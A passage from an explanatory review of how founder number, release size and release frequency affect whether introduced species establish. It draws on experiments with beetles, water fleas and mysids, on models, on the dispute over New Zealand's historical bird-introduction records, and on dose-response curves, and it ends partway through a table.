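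The same imprecision can make it seem that establishment requires a minimum number of founders when it doesn't. If single founders succeed 5% of the time, about 60% of experiments that release ten of them separately will have no successes, which could lead an experimenter to conclude that one founder is never enough. Few of these field experiments made more than ten releases of any one size, so they are poor at distinguishing a very low chance of establishment from none.

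For some species, very small groups do as well as large ones. In *Relative importance of colonist quantity, quality, and arrival frequency* (2017), introductions of two water fleas (*Daphnia pulicaria*) did as well as larger or more frequent introductions. *Daphnia* can reproduce without mating, so a lone female can quickly build up a population. Argentine ant colonies with only ten workers can also grow quickly. In a field experiment, colonies of that size persisted for up to two months, and starting with more workers did not make persistence more likely.

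Such success may be less common in the wild. *Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations* cites field surveys on Finnish islands, where new populations of three *Daphnia* species had extinction rates approaching 50% in their first year. The surveyors suggested rapid environmental change and a lack of genetic diversity as causes. A laboratory experiment can easily exclude both, and would then overestimate the chance that two founders establish a population in a rock pool.

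### How far the results apply

The length of an experiment can change its result. When Williams and colleagues searched their plants after ten weeks, they found no pupae at any of the ten sites that had received two or four beetles. By week 19, groups of both sizes had produced pupae at one or more sites. Ending the experiment at ten weeks would have suggested that groups this small always failed. The 19-week count probably overstated establishment, because the researchers expected winter to kill some of the populations they had counted as established.

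Some effects of founder number take longer to appear. *Propagule size and sex ratio influence colonisation dynamics* describes the release of *Anolis* lizards on nine small islands in groups that differed in size and sex ratio. By the third reproductive season, each lizard produced more offspring on islands that had received more founders. Populations that started with too many males shrank in the first year but grew in the second. A one-year study would have overstated the lasting effect of sex ratio and could have missed a later benefit of numbers. However, only nine islands were divided among several combinations of group size and sex ratio, so differences between the islands themselves could have strongly influenced the results.

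Experiments also differ in what they count as a failure. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* describes a test of inbreeding in parasitic wasps that began with one virgin female and one male. The researchers excluded pairs that did not mate or did not parasitise a host, because those failures had nothing to do with inbreeding. That was sensible for a test of inbreeding, but failure to breed is one of the main risks for a pair of founders, so an estimate of the chance of establishment that left it out would be too high.

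Small plots and containers create another difficulty because a large group can run out of room. Williams and colleagues think that their one-metre patches became crowded at the higher release sizes, which prompted beetles to leave. Those beetles were lost because there were no other host plants nearby. This left a very narrow range between too few beetles and too many. In a large stand of weeds, adding founders might have kept helping well beyond 64. Closed containers bias results in favour of small groups, because animals that cannot wander off are more likely to meet a mate.

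Most of the species in these experiments breed quickly, because experimenters need to observe several generations during a project. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, a review of research on flour beetles, points out that colonisation is rare and hard to observe in nature but can be repeated many times in a laboratory. However, a fast-breeding insect may spend only weeks at dangerously low numbers, while a bird or mammal that raises a few young each year may stay there for much longer. We therefore can't assume that the number of founders that was enough for a psyllid would be enough for a parrot.

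Researchers choose species that they expect to survive and sites that suit them. Randomly assigning release sizes does not make those species or sites representative. For such species and sites, the experiments give good evidence that adding founders often causes more populations to establish, and the field releases show this under ordinary weather and predation. The experiments cannot show that founder number matters more than species' traits, because most used one species or two close relatives, so traits hardly varied.

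In an experiment that compared two very different zooplankton species, the effect of introduction effort depended on the species. The treatments made little difference to *Daphnia pulicaria*, but the survival of *Skistodiaptomus oregonensis* depended strongly on how often colonists arrived. *Relative importance of colonist quantity, quality, and arrival frequency* concludes that many species may be well suited to succeeding from a few founders. To find out how common such species are, researchers need to compare far more species than anyone has released in a controlled experiment.

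## One large release or many small ones

Williams and colleagues compared releases of two and 64 *Tradescantia* beetles, and the larger release also involved more beetles in total. Such an experiment cannot show how best to divide a fixed number of animals, such as whether to release 100 beetles at once or in ten groups of ten.

If each founder's line survives or dies out independently, dividing the founders among several releases doesn't change the probability that the introduction fails. Suppose each line dies out with probability *q*. One group of 100 fails with probability *q*¹⁰⁰. A group of ten fails with probability *q*¹⁰, and ten such groups all fail with probability (*q*¹⁰)¹⁰, which is also *q*¹⁰⁰. If *q* is 0.9, this probability is about three in 100,000. Dividing the founders matters only if they share risks or affect each other's chances.

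Risks shared by all the founders in a release favour many small releases over one large one. Suppose each release independently has an equal chance of good or bad conditions. In good conditions each founder's line dies out with probability 0.9, and in bad conditions every founder dies. A single release of 100 is almost certain to succeed in good conditions, so it establishes about 50% of the time. A release of ten succeeds only about 33% of the time, but at least one of ten such releases succeeds about 98% of the time.

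An Allee effect can reverse this ranking. Suppose in good conditions groups of 20 or more do as well as before, but in smaller groups the death rate is 1.25 times the birth rate. A group of ten then has only about a 3% chance of establishing, even in good conditions. The table shows the chance that at least one population establishes from 100 founders, assuming the groups never mix.

| Releases | No Allee effect | Allee threshold at 20 |
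|---|---|---|
| 1 release of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 releases of 50 | 75% | 74% |
| 4 releases of 25 | 92% | 77% |
| 10 releases of 10 | 98% | 16% |
| 100 releases of 1 | 99% | 5% |

With the Allee effect, four releases of 25 do best, because each group starts above the Allee threshold and there are still four chances of good conditions. In general, splitting a release in half helps if the chance that both halves fail is lower than the chance that the undivided group fails.

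### When each strategy wins

Haccou and Iwasa (1996), in *Establishment Probability in Fluctuating Environments*, modelled invaders that reproduce asexually, and so don't need to find mates, and whose average number of offspring varies at random. According to Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, several small introductions in this model are more likely in the long run to establish a population than one large one, although a more variable environment lowers the chance for both.

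A new population is most likely to die out in its first few generations, so its fate depends strongly on when it arrives, as Haccou points out in *Implications of environmental fluctuations for establishment probability*. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, as Haccou and Iwasa assume, a founder has a 14% chance of leaving no offspring in a good period, when the average is two, and a 61% chance in a bad period, when the average is 0.5. Releasing animals in several periods makes it more likely that some arrive in a good one.

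This advantage shrinks if good and bad periods come in long runs. Haccou and Serra (2021), in *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments*, report that in earlier models the chance of at least one success in a limited number of attempts fell as conditions in successive periods became more alike. If all ten releases of ten in the worked example fell within the same run of good or bad conditions, their combined chance without an Allee effect would drop from 98% to 50%, no better than a single release of 100. Haccou and Serra also note that if releases continue indefinitely and each has some chance of success, one will eventually succeed. The chance of eventual success then doesn't help in choosing between strategies.

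*Decomposing propagule pressure* (Wittmann, Metzler and colleagues, 2014) uses models to compare how quickly invasions succeed when the same average number of individuals arrives per unit of time, in either frequent small releases or rare large ones. Frequent small releases lead to faster invasions if the population tends to grow at every stage. Rare large releases are faster if the population tends to shrink throughout, or if it must get through one stage in which it shrinks, as under a strong Allee effect.

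Wittmann (2013), in *Stochastic models for the ecology and population genetics of introduced species*, explains the difference between large and small releases through variability. Large, rare releases make population size vary more. This helps a population that would otherwise shrink, because only an unusual rise can let it establish, but it harms one that would grow anyway. Suppose a population loses half its members every week while it has fewer than 20 animals, and grows once it reaches 20. If one newcomer arrives each week, the population hovers around two. If 52 arrive together once a year, it starts well above 20 and grows.

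Even so, Wittmann and colleagues found that in many of these cases success correlated more strongly with the average number of arrivals per unit of time (release size multiplied by release frequency) than with either size or frequency alone. How a given total is divided among releases can therefore matter even when the total is the better predictor.

Biological control programmes usually want several established populations, so they must choose both the number of release sites and the number of insects to release at each. In the worked example without an Allee effect, ten releases of ten produce 3.3 populations on average, compared with 0.5 for one release of 100. Grevstad simulated this choice in a second 1999 paper, separate from her loosestrife experiment. Sinclair (2018) reports in *The relative importance of population size, colonist quality, and colonist arrival frequency* that in these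 simulations larger releases did better mainly when there was an Allee effect, and smaller, more numerous ones did better otherwise. Small releases had an especially large advantage when environments varied, and the variation in Grevstad's model was severe enough to cause frequent catastrophic losses.

In *Optimal release strategies for biological control agents*, Shea and Possingham (2000) used stochastic dynamic programming to find how the best release strategy changes during a programme, given limits on time and on the supply of insects. This method works backwards from the end of the programme to find the best action in every situation that could arise. When few sites had well-established populations, a few large releases were best, presumably because a secure population is worth more when there are hardly any others. In other situations, the best strategy shifted from a few large releases,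 through a mixture of sizes, to many small ones as small groups became more likely to establish. Managers rarely know that probability at the start, so Shea and Possingham recommend releases of various sizes early on to learn which size works.

### Different sites or different years

Groups released at separate sites, unlike those released over time at one site, cannot add to each other's numbers, so each has to overcome any Allee effect alone. Using several sites lowers the risk of losing every group to bad conditions only if conditions differ between the sites, and neighbouring sites often share the same drought or frost.

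At a single site, later arrivals join whatever remains of earlier groups. Suppose ten animals arrive each year and the population loses a fifth of its members between releases. It numbers 10 after the first release, 18 after the second and about 24 after the third. It has then passed a threshold of 20, which no group of ten could reach alone. If it loses half its members between releases, however, it numbers 10, 15 and then 17.5, approaching 20 but never exceeding it. The same series of releases can therefore succeed or fail depending on how quickly a small population shrinks between them.

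Later releases can also refound a population that has died out, but animals held back for them miss earlier chances to breed. This may explain why a single large release worked best in a model of introduced birds by Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn (2014), even when environments varied greatly. As Sinclair explains, introducing all the birds at once maximised their potential to reproduce. Inbreeding in the model especially harmed populations that started from several small releases.

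Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn suggested that growth rates could explain why they and Grevstad reached opposite conclusions. Their bird populations multiplied by an average of 1.0 to 1.38, compared with 2.0 in Grevstad's model. But the two models also differed in whether releases were separated by time or by distance, and in how severe the bad conditions were. Drolet and Locke (2016) changed only the Allee effect in their simulations. More, smaller releases did better without an Allee effect, and fewer, larger releases did better with one.

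### Experiments with a fixed total

Few experiments have tested these predictions fairly. In the New Zealand psyllid experiment, release size predicted establishment better than the number of releases did, but the largest releases also used the most insects in total. In a fish experiment by Britton and Gozlan (2013), the fish established every time they were introduced in several releases, so the results could not show which way of dividing them was best.

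Koontz and colleagues started 842 populations of flour beetles, releasing a total of 20 beetles in each. They released all 20 in one generation, ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. The beetles lived on corn flour mixed with less than 1% of their usual food. The researchers expected populations to multiply by 1.2 each generation on this mixture, instead of by 3.36 on their usual food. About half of the populations received the same mixture throughout. The others received a new mixture each generation, with expected growth ranging from 0.88 to 1.33.

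After seven generations, about 98% of the populations founded by five releases of four had survived, compared with about 80% of those founded by one release of 20 or two releases of ten. Varying the food made no detectable difference to these survival rates. The variation was similar to that in wild bird populations but much milder than the all-or-nothing conditions in the worked example, so repeated releases had less to protect against.

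Later releases helped a good deal by restarting populations that had died out. This happened at least once in 104 of the 602 populations that received more than one release, and three times in one of them. Restarted populations were still less likely to last until the seventh generation than those that had never died out (82% compared with 92%), because the beetles released before the extinction had left no surviving descendants.

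However, part of the difference between the strategies came from when the researchers counted. By then, a population founded by one release had had seven generations to die out, while one founded by five releases had received its last beetles only three generations earlier. When Koontz and colleagues compared each population three generations after its final release, five releases of four beetles had a 99% chance of establishment, not statistically distinguishable from the chance for a single release of 20. Two releases of ten did worst, at 92%. More releases still generally produced larger populations.

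A model of the beetles' births and deaths only partly predicted these results. In its simulations, more, smaller releases did better after seven generations, but fewer, larger releases did better three generations after the last arrival. The real populations established at least as often as the simulated ones and grew larger. Koontz and colleagues suspect a genetic cause that the model left out, such as adaptation to corn flour. New arrivals may have reduced inbreeding or kept populations alive long enough to adapt. But too many newcomers can dilute local adaptations, which might be why two releases of ten beetles each did badly.

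Stray eggs from other boxes may also have helped the real populations. Forty-nine populations had only one beetle and no further releases due. All of them should have died out, but 12 persisted because of stray eggs. The researchers recorded such populations as extinct, but they could not use this check to detect stray eggs in populations of two or more.

*Prior adaptation, diversity, and introduction frequency* (Vahsen, Shea and colleagues, 2018) describes another flour beetle experiment, which introduced groups of 15, 30 or 60 eggs. Larger totals did better, but the size of the advantage depended on how often the eggs arrived, how diverse they were, and whether they came from beetles already adapted to the new environment.

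Sinclair and Arnott (2016), in *Strength in size not numbers*, found that single large introductions led to higher numbers and a better chance of survival than smaller, more frequent ones. They studied *Hemimysis anomala*, a small shrimp-like animal that reproduces sexually and gathers in swarms, in 108 outdoor 200-litre tanks. Each tank received a total of two to 24 animals, either all at once or in two or four weekly batches.

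An Allee effect is a plausible reason. When Sinclair and Arnott divided eight animals into four batches, each batch was a single pair, so if one of the first pair died, the other had no mate until the following week. Swarming can also help these animals feed and breed, and it saves them energy when swimming. Koontz and colleagues, by contrast, assumed all their female beetles had mated before release, which would have removed one of the main disadvantages of arriving in a small group.

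Timing may also have mattered. Sinclair and Arnott made all their introductions within three weeks, too short a time to spread the risk across good and bad seasons. They also checked survival only about five weeks after the average animal arrived, and counted a population as surviving if they found a single individual. Young *Hemimysis* can mature in just under a month, so the experiment measured early survival more than establishment.

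Two other experiments fit this pattern. In Pacific oysters, Hedge, O'Connor and Johnston (2012) found that several small introductions led to 65% greater abundance than one large one. Sinclair attributes this to something like crowding, which harms large groups more than small ones. In asexually reproducing water fleas, Drake, Baggenstos and Lodge (2005) found that dividing the total into several releases hardly affected persistence. According to *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (2012), the product of release size and frequency predicted persistence well, and adding either one separately did not significantly improve the prediction. The formula for independent founders implies the same result, but Koontz and colleagues point out that the experimenters stopped introductions once a population had died out. Later releases therefore could not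 refound it, which removed one of the main advantages of repeated releases.

Sinclair and Arnott conclude that, for species that reproduce sexually, limiting the size of each release can be the most effective way to prevent establishment. The flour beetles in Koontz's experiment also reproduce sexually, yet repeated small releases did at least as well as a single large one. Knowing how a species reproduces is therefore not enough to predict which strategy will work better. It also matters whether females arrive already mated and whether newcomers arrive before the earlier founders have died.

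## Historical records and the meta-analyses built on them

Biologists have relied on records of deliberate animal releases, often from more than a century ago, to compare dozens of species at once. Birds in New Zealand became the main case. Settlers there founded acclimatisation societies in the late nineteenth century, and members paid annual dues to buy and release foreign animals for sport, pest control or nostalgia. G. M. Thomson compiled the societies' records in a 1922 book, and most later figures for how many birds of each species were released in New Zealand trace back to it.

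### Birds in New Zealand

In *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds*, Veltman, Nee and Crawley (1996) used these records to total the birds of each species that people had released across the country. Nee (2002) later wrote that biological differences between species explained surprisingly little of the variation in success, and that success depended instead on how often and in what numbers people introduced a species.

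On Hawaii and Saint Helena, introduced passerines (the order that includes sparrows, finches and thrushes) had established more often when fewer other introduced species were present, which biologists had taken as strong evidence of competition. Duncan (1997), in *The role of competition and introduction effort*, tested this idea and the effect of introduction effort in four New Zealand districts, each with its own acclimatisation society. He concluded that striking patterns of success could simply result from variation in effort.

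*A reassessment of the role of propagule pressure* (Moulton, Cropper and Avery, 2011) lists Duncan's counts for 41 species. The 14 species that established have a median total of 596 birds across the four districts, while the 27 that failed have a median of 11. Exceptions include the cirl bunting, which established from a recorded total of 11 birds, and the noisy miner, an Australian honeyeater, which failed despite a total of 504.

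Forsyth and Duncan (2001), in *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions*, found that introductions of both hoofed mammals and birds were more likely to succeed when more animals were released. When equal numbers were released, hoofed mammals were much more likely than birds to succeed.

### Errors in the counts

Moulton and Cropper have argued in a series of papers that the bird records cannot support the conclusions others draw from them. One objection is that the counts are unreliable. Moulton and colleagues found that Veltman's and Duncan's totals differed for 26 of 42 species, although both relied on the same basic sources. For 13 of these species, Duncan's total for four societies was larger than Veltman's total for the whole country, so at least one total must be wrong. Duncan lists 434 skylarks for the Canterbury society, whereas Thomson lists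 31.

The house sparrows of Wanganui show how such differences arise. The ornithologist Walter Buller wrote in 1888 that the local society had successfully advertised for 100 pairs, so Duncan counted 200 birds. But 20 years earlier, Buller had reported that the advertisement brought in only four sparrows, which had nested successfully.

Pipek (2015) agreed that earlier researchers used inconsistent numbers, but also found mistakes in the critics' work. A 2014 paper by Moulton's group had counted releases elsewhere in New Zealand, or even in other countries, as releases in the Otago society's region.

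Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) reply in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* that all data contain errors, and that Moulton and Cropper have not explained why these errors should create a false effect of founder number. Random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker. Experimenters also find the effect when they count the animals themselves.

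Some of the errors may not be random, however. Ten species on Duncan's list may never have been released into the wild, according to a 1981 catalogue of bird introductions. Duncan had counts for nine of them, all between two and 16 birds, and all nine appear as failures. If these birds stayed in cages, including them makes small releases look less successful than they were. But this error cannot account for the difference, because removing all nine species raises the median for failed species only from 11 to 13, still far below 596.

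### Releases made after the outcome was known

A more serious objection is that success may have led to large totals, rather than large totals to success. Suppose colonists release 20 birds of each of two species. One establishes, and farmers in other districts ask for it because it eats caterpillars, so the colonists release 300 more. The other disappears, and nobody tries again. The record then contains a success with 320 birds and a failure with 20, even though both species started with the same number.

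Moulton and colleagues think this happened often in New Zealand. Insect outbreaks threatened farming there, and one train had to stop because the caterpillars it had crushed made the rails too slippery. Farmers had good reason to order a useful bird directly instead of waiting years for it to spread to them. People may also have ordered more birds before they knew an earlier release had succeeded.

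To exclude unnecessary releases, they compared the smallest successful release of each established species, in any of the four districts, with the largest release of each failed species. They sorted these releases into classes of 2–10, 11–100 and more than 100 birds. Across both main islands, the established and failed species did not differ significantly. They differed significantly only on the North Island, and only with Duncan's longer list of species.

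This comparison can hide a real effect, because it selects low numbers for successful species and high numbers for failed ones. For example, one species might establish in four districts from releases of 20, 90, 150 and 400 birds, while another fails in all four from releases of 5, 10, 30 and 60. The comparison uses 20 for the successful species and 60 for the failed one, so the failed species appears to have had more founders. But its average release was 26 birds, compared with 165 for the successful species.

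Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues accept that researchers should separate releases made before establishment from those made after it, but reply that success did not consistently lead to further introductions in the historical records they had analysed earlier. That analysis tested six predictions of the idea that success led to more releases, and the New Zealand passerine records contradicted all six. They also found that founder number predicted success among birds released only once. This is the strongest part of their reply, since a single release cannot include birds added later. However, people may have sent larger shipments of hardier species.

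People also repeat releases after a failure, which can bias the record in the opposite direction. Suppose a society releases ten birds of a species each year until the species establishes or ten years have passed. A species that establishes at the first attempt has a total of ten, and one that never establishes has a total of 100. In a comparison of totals, releasing more birds would appear to make failure more likely. If a species succeeds at the eighth attempt, its total of 80 overstates how many birds founded the surviving population.

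Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, point out that a historical total does not show which of these happened. Hunters' groups also added game birds to established populations. One widely used dataset includes a total of 4,114,235 common pheasants, almost certainly more than were needed to start a population. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues reply that, where the number of releases is known, founder number still predicts success after controlling for it.

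Moulton, Cropper and colleagues (2011) extended the critics' case from New Zealand to Australia in *A reassessment of historical records of avian introductions to Australia*, arguing that the Australian records do not support the effect of propagule pressure either.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Private individuals also released birds in New Zealand, but no records of those releases are available. Small private releases that failed were probably the easiest to forget. Leaving them out would make small releases look more successful than they were, and therefore make the effect of founder number look weaker.

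Suppose people make 100 small releases, of which 20 establish, and 100 large ones, of which 60 establish. The odds of establishment are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so they are 20/80 = 0.25 for small releases and 60/40 = 1.5 for large ones. The odds are six times as high for large releases. The table shows how missing failures would change this ratio.

| Missing from the record | Small releases that established | Large releases that established | Odds for large releases ÷ odds for small |
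|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 6 |
| Half of the failed small releases | 20 of 60 (33%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 3 |
| Half of the failures of both sizes | 20 of 60 (33%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 6 |
| Half of the failed large releases | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 12 |

If large and small failures are equally likely to be missing, the ratio stays correct, although introductions of every size seem more likely to succeed than they were. The effect is exaggerated only if large failures are missing more often than small ones. That seems less likely, because a large shipment cost more and involved more people, but a society might have preferred not to publicise an expensive failure.

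Unrecorded successes can exaggerate the effect of founder number. If four birds released privately by a settler founded a population and a society later released 200 more, the record would contain only the society's birds, and the success would be wrongly attributed to them. Unrecorded releases can therefore bias the estimated effect in either direction, even if unrecorded failures mostly weaken it.

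### The 2018 meta-analysis

Moulton and colleagues had reason to suspect that the effect of founder number came mainly from the peculiarities of New Zealand's records, since 13 of 18 bird studies that one book cited in support of propagule pressure dealt at least partly with New Zealand. If so, the effect should be weaker elsewhere. Cassey and colleagues tested this by combining studies of many kinds of organism from many places. They also measured how large the effects were, whereas Colautti's 2006 review had counted significant results.

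The researchers searched three databases, found about 3,000 papers and examined 769 closely. They rejected 713 of these, most often because the papers dealt with spread rather than establishment, or because they inferred founder numbers from genetic data. The remaining 56 studies, published between 1986 and 2016, reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment, of which 61 were for vertebrates, 25 for invertebrates and 10 for plants. Since several studies used the same or overlapping data, the researchers sorted the relationships into 43 groups so that repeated analyses would not be counted as independent evidence.

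To compare studies that used different statistics, they converted each result to a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, and then to Fisher's *Z*:

*Z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

This conversion makes correlations easier to average because the size of their sampling errors no longer depends on how strong they are. The mean was 0.47, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true mean with 95% probability, given the model) of 0.34 to 0.59. A *Z* of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Squaring that gives 0.19, so propagule pressure was associated with very roughly a fifth of the variation in outcomes.

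The effects varied widely around this mean. Sampling error accounted for only about 3% of the variation, while 19% lay between studies and 78% between relationships within the same study or group. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about 15% of them are zero or negative. The average effect was positive in every subset Cassey and colleagues examined, so their description of the relationship as remarkably consistent is fair for the average, but adding founders might not help in every case.

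The clearest difference was that studies that included other predictors found a weaker effect. This may be because founder number partly stands in for something else, such as how many young a species produces each year. Adding predictors also leaves less variation for any one of them to explain, unless they are uncorrelated.

Effects were smaller in plants than in animals, perhaps because many successful alien plants can reproduce without a partner. Effects did not differ detectably between experiments, historical records and proxies, or between local and global studies. But only 11 relationships came from experiments and five from local studies, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

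It also found no sign that counting individuals and counting release events gave different results. The mean was 0.51 for the 56 relationships based on counts of individuals, and 0.48 for all 70 relationships, including the 14 based on counts of releases. These 14 are too few to show that the two measures predict establishment equally well.

How researchers handled founder numbers mattered more. Effects looked larger when studies sorted releases into a few size classes. Cassey and colleagues warn against this because researchers who choose the boundaries after seeing the data can exaggerate the effect. Effects were also stronger when the smallest and largest releases differed by about 100 individuals or fewer. Including many much larger releases can dilute the effect, since extra founders add little once establishment is likely.

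Eight studies had analysed the birds that acclimatisation societies introduced to New Zealand. The mean effect for these studies was 0.74, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.99. Cassey and colleagues conclude that the effect there is not notably larger than elsewhere, because this interval overlaps the overall one. The overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion, since the overall mean of 0.47 falls just outside New Zealand's interval and New Zealand's mean is well above the overall interval. The effect may well be stronger in New Zealand, but studies from other places also support an effect of propagule pressure.

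The researchers found no evidence of publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish striking results more readily than null ones. However, a test for publication bias cannot detect failed releases that nobody recorded, because every published study of the same archive would lack them.

Eleven experimental studies provided raw data on which populations survived. In these studies, each tenfold increase in the number of founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (interval 7 to 18.5).

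### Bird introductions worldwide

The dispute then moved to a worldwide set of 832 bird introductions that the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues had published in 2012. Moulton and Cropper divided the introductions into 38 classes by the number of birds released. Combining these classes gives the following success rates.

| Birds released | Introductions | Established |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 28% |
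| 11–100 | 308 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 40% |

The success rate rises with release size up to 1,000 birds, but less steeply than one might expect if the number of founders decided most outcomes. More than a quarter of the smallest releases established populations, and nearly half of the releases of 101 to 1,000 birds failed.

Moulton and Cropper reasoned that founder number should matter most in the smallest groups, but found no trend in establishment success among releases of two to ten birds. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues objected that this range is too narrow, since success should be low throughout it. They found an effect among releases of two to 49 birds.

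Moulton and Cropper also found no significant relationship across their 38 classes. They found one when they analysed the introductions individually, but distrusted it because the data combined so many species, places and periods. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues argue that the null result came from a faulty analysis. Each class contained between 4 and 227 introductions, and a correct analysis has to give more weight to the larger classes. The next table converts the published estimates to a common scale, on which a value of 1 would mean that founder number has no effect.

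| Analysis | Change in the odds of establishment for ten times as many founders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moulton and Cropper, 38 classes | × 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, same classes, correctly weighted | × 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, individual introductions | × 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, allowing for bird order, family and location | × 2.6 | 2.1 to 3.2 |

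The effect becomes stronger in the last row partly because of game birds, which make up almost half of the records. People tend to release them in large numbers, but they establish less often than other birds released in equal numbers. Pooling them with other birds therefore makes large releases look less effective than they are.

The reanalysis provides good evidence that founder number affects success in these records, but other factors matter too. In the last model, founder number accounted for about 12.5% of the variation, while founder number, order, family and location together accounted for 48%. These figures don't directly compare single causes, since a label such as "Hawaii" covers climate, predators, food and everything else that distinguishes the islands.

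Measured by odds, the historical effect is also much weaker than the elevenfold increase in the experiments. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as statistically indistinguishable, as the 2018 meta-analysis found when it compared correlations, but a correlation depends on how widely founder numbers vary. Very large releases do not explain the difference in odds, because even among releases of two to 49 birds the odds of establishment rose only about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in the number released. Errors in the counts could have weakened the historical effect, as could the many releases in places where a species could not survive. The experiments also involved different species, mostly invertebrates, and sites that researchers had chosen or prepared.

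Whether an introduced species establishes can depend heavily on where it is released. Moulton and Cropper report that 13 of 17 game bird species failed every time people released them in the continental United States, but 10 of those 13 succeeded elsewhere in the world. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues agree that an unfavourable location is a major cause of failure and that a large founding group cannot overcome it.

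In *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide*, Redding and colleagues (2019) directly compared the effects of location, species and founder number, using a global database that recorded the place and date of each introduction. They found that success depended mainly on conditions at the location, especially how well the climate suited the species and whether other groups of alien species were present. Founder number and species' traits had secondary but important effects.

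Both sides cite this study. Moulton and Cropper use it as evidence that location matters at least as much as founder number. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, some of whom worked on it, point out that founder number explained more variation than any other single variable, even though the location variables together explained more. Both claims can be true. If founder number explained 10% of the variation and four features of the location explained 6% each, founder number would be the strongest single predictor, but the location features would together explain 24%.

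The importance of other alien species is harder to interpret. Earlier arrivals might help introduced birds, for example by providing food plants the birds already eat. Or people may have changed the land in ways that suit many alien species at once, in which case the other aliens are a sign of good conditions rather than a cause of the birds' success.

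## How establishment probability rises with founder number

Adding a hundred birds to an introduction may greatly raise the chance of establishment if it starts with ten, but hardly change it if it starts with a thousand. A single figure for the effect of founder number, such as a correlation, hides this difference. A dose-response curve (also called a risk–release curve) shows it by giving the probability of establishment for each number of founders. Gertzen, Leung and Yan (2011), in *Propagule pressure, Allee effects and the probability of establishment*, point out that researchers have rarely measured such curves, particularly for aquatic species.

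### A formula with two parameters

Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, used a formula that later researchers adopted. It gives the probability that *N* founders establish as

*P* = 1 − exp(−*αN*ᶜ)

where exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The parameter *α* sets how quickly the curve rises, and *c* sets its shape.

If *c* is 1, the formula is equivalent to the one for independent founders, with *α* equal to −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that a founder's line dies out. A *q* of 0.97 gives an *α* of about 0.03. If *c* is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, as it is under a strong Allee effect. If *c* is below 1, extra founders add less than they would if each had the same independent chance.

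When the risk of establishment is low, it is roughly *αN*ᶜ, so halving the number of founders divides the risk by about 2ᶜ. The benefit of halving depends on both *c* and the starting number. The table compares independent founders (*q* = 0.97) with a hypothetical case that has an Allee effect (*c* = 2, *α* = 0.0004).

| Founders before and after halving | Independent founders | Allee effect |
|---|---|---|
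| 1,000 → 500 | over 99.9% → over 99.9% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |
| 100 → 50 | 95% → 78% | 98% → 63% |
| 10 → 5 | 26% → 14% | 4% → 1% |

If founders succeed or fail independently, halving a group of 100 cuts the risk of establishment by less than a fifth, while halving a group of ten cuts it by almost half. With the Allee effect, halving the group of ten cuts the risk by three-quarters. An agency that starts with thousands of arrivals could halve them, see no fall in invasions and wrongly conclude that the number of arrivals doesn't matter.

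Leung and colleagues applied their method to zebra mussels in 1,589 inland lakes in Michigan. Nobody had counted the mussels arriving, so they estimated arrivals from a model of boat traffic. They fitted the curve with and without an Allee effect, using records from 1992 to 1996, and then tested both versions on invasions from the next five years. With an Allee effect, the average predicted probability of invasion was four times as high for lakes that were later invaded as for lakes that were not, compared with only twice as high without one.

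This is good evidence that the S-shaped curve predicts invasions better, but weaker evidence that an Allee effect is the reason. If boats bound for busy lakes each carried more mussels, the number of mussels arriving would rise faster than boat traffic. The curve would then look S-shaped even if every mussel had the same chance of success.

According to the National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, part of an American report on ballast water, the curve for a single population can in theory take only two shapes. It either rises fastest at the start and then flattens, or is S-shaped. Real data may still fit a straight line best, because there are too few points to reveal a bend or because other causes of failure hide it. A straight line would imply that halving the number of founders always halves the risk, but in the table, halving a group of 100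 independent founders reduces the risk by far less than half.

### Variation among sites

The formula for independent founders uses the same chance of success for every founder at every site. But if half of all sites cannot support a species, the average establishment probability across sites cannot exceed 50%, because adding founders makes success almost certain at the suitable sites and has no effect at the others.

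Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, uses an equation that he and three colleagues published in 2014 to allow for less extreme variation. Each founder leaves a surviving line with probability *p*, which differs between introductions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If *u* and *v* are the two parameters of that distribution, the average probability of establishment is

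*P* = 1 − B(*u*, *v* + *N*) / B(*u*, *v*)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. The mean of *p* is *u*/(*u* + *v*), and for a given mean, a smaller *u* + *v* means more variation.

Extra founders add less under this equation because each failure makes it more likely that the site is poor. The first founder fails with probability *v*/(*u* + *v*). If it fails, the second fails with the higher probability (*v* + 1)/(*u* + *v* + 1), and so on. With *u* at 0.3 and *v* at 9.7, the first founder fails with probability 0.97. If 100 founders have already failed, the next fails with probability 0.997.

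The table applies this to three sets of sites where a single founder has the same average chance of success, 3%.

| Founders | *p* is 0.03 at every site | *p* is 0.06 at half the sites and 0 at the rest | *p* follows a beta distribution (*u* = 0.3, *v* = 9.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
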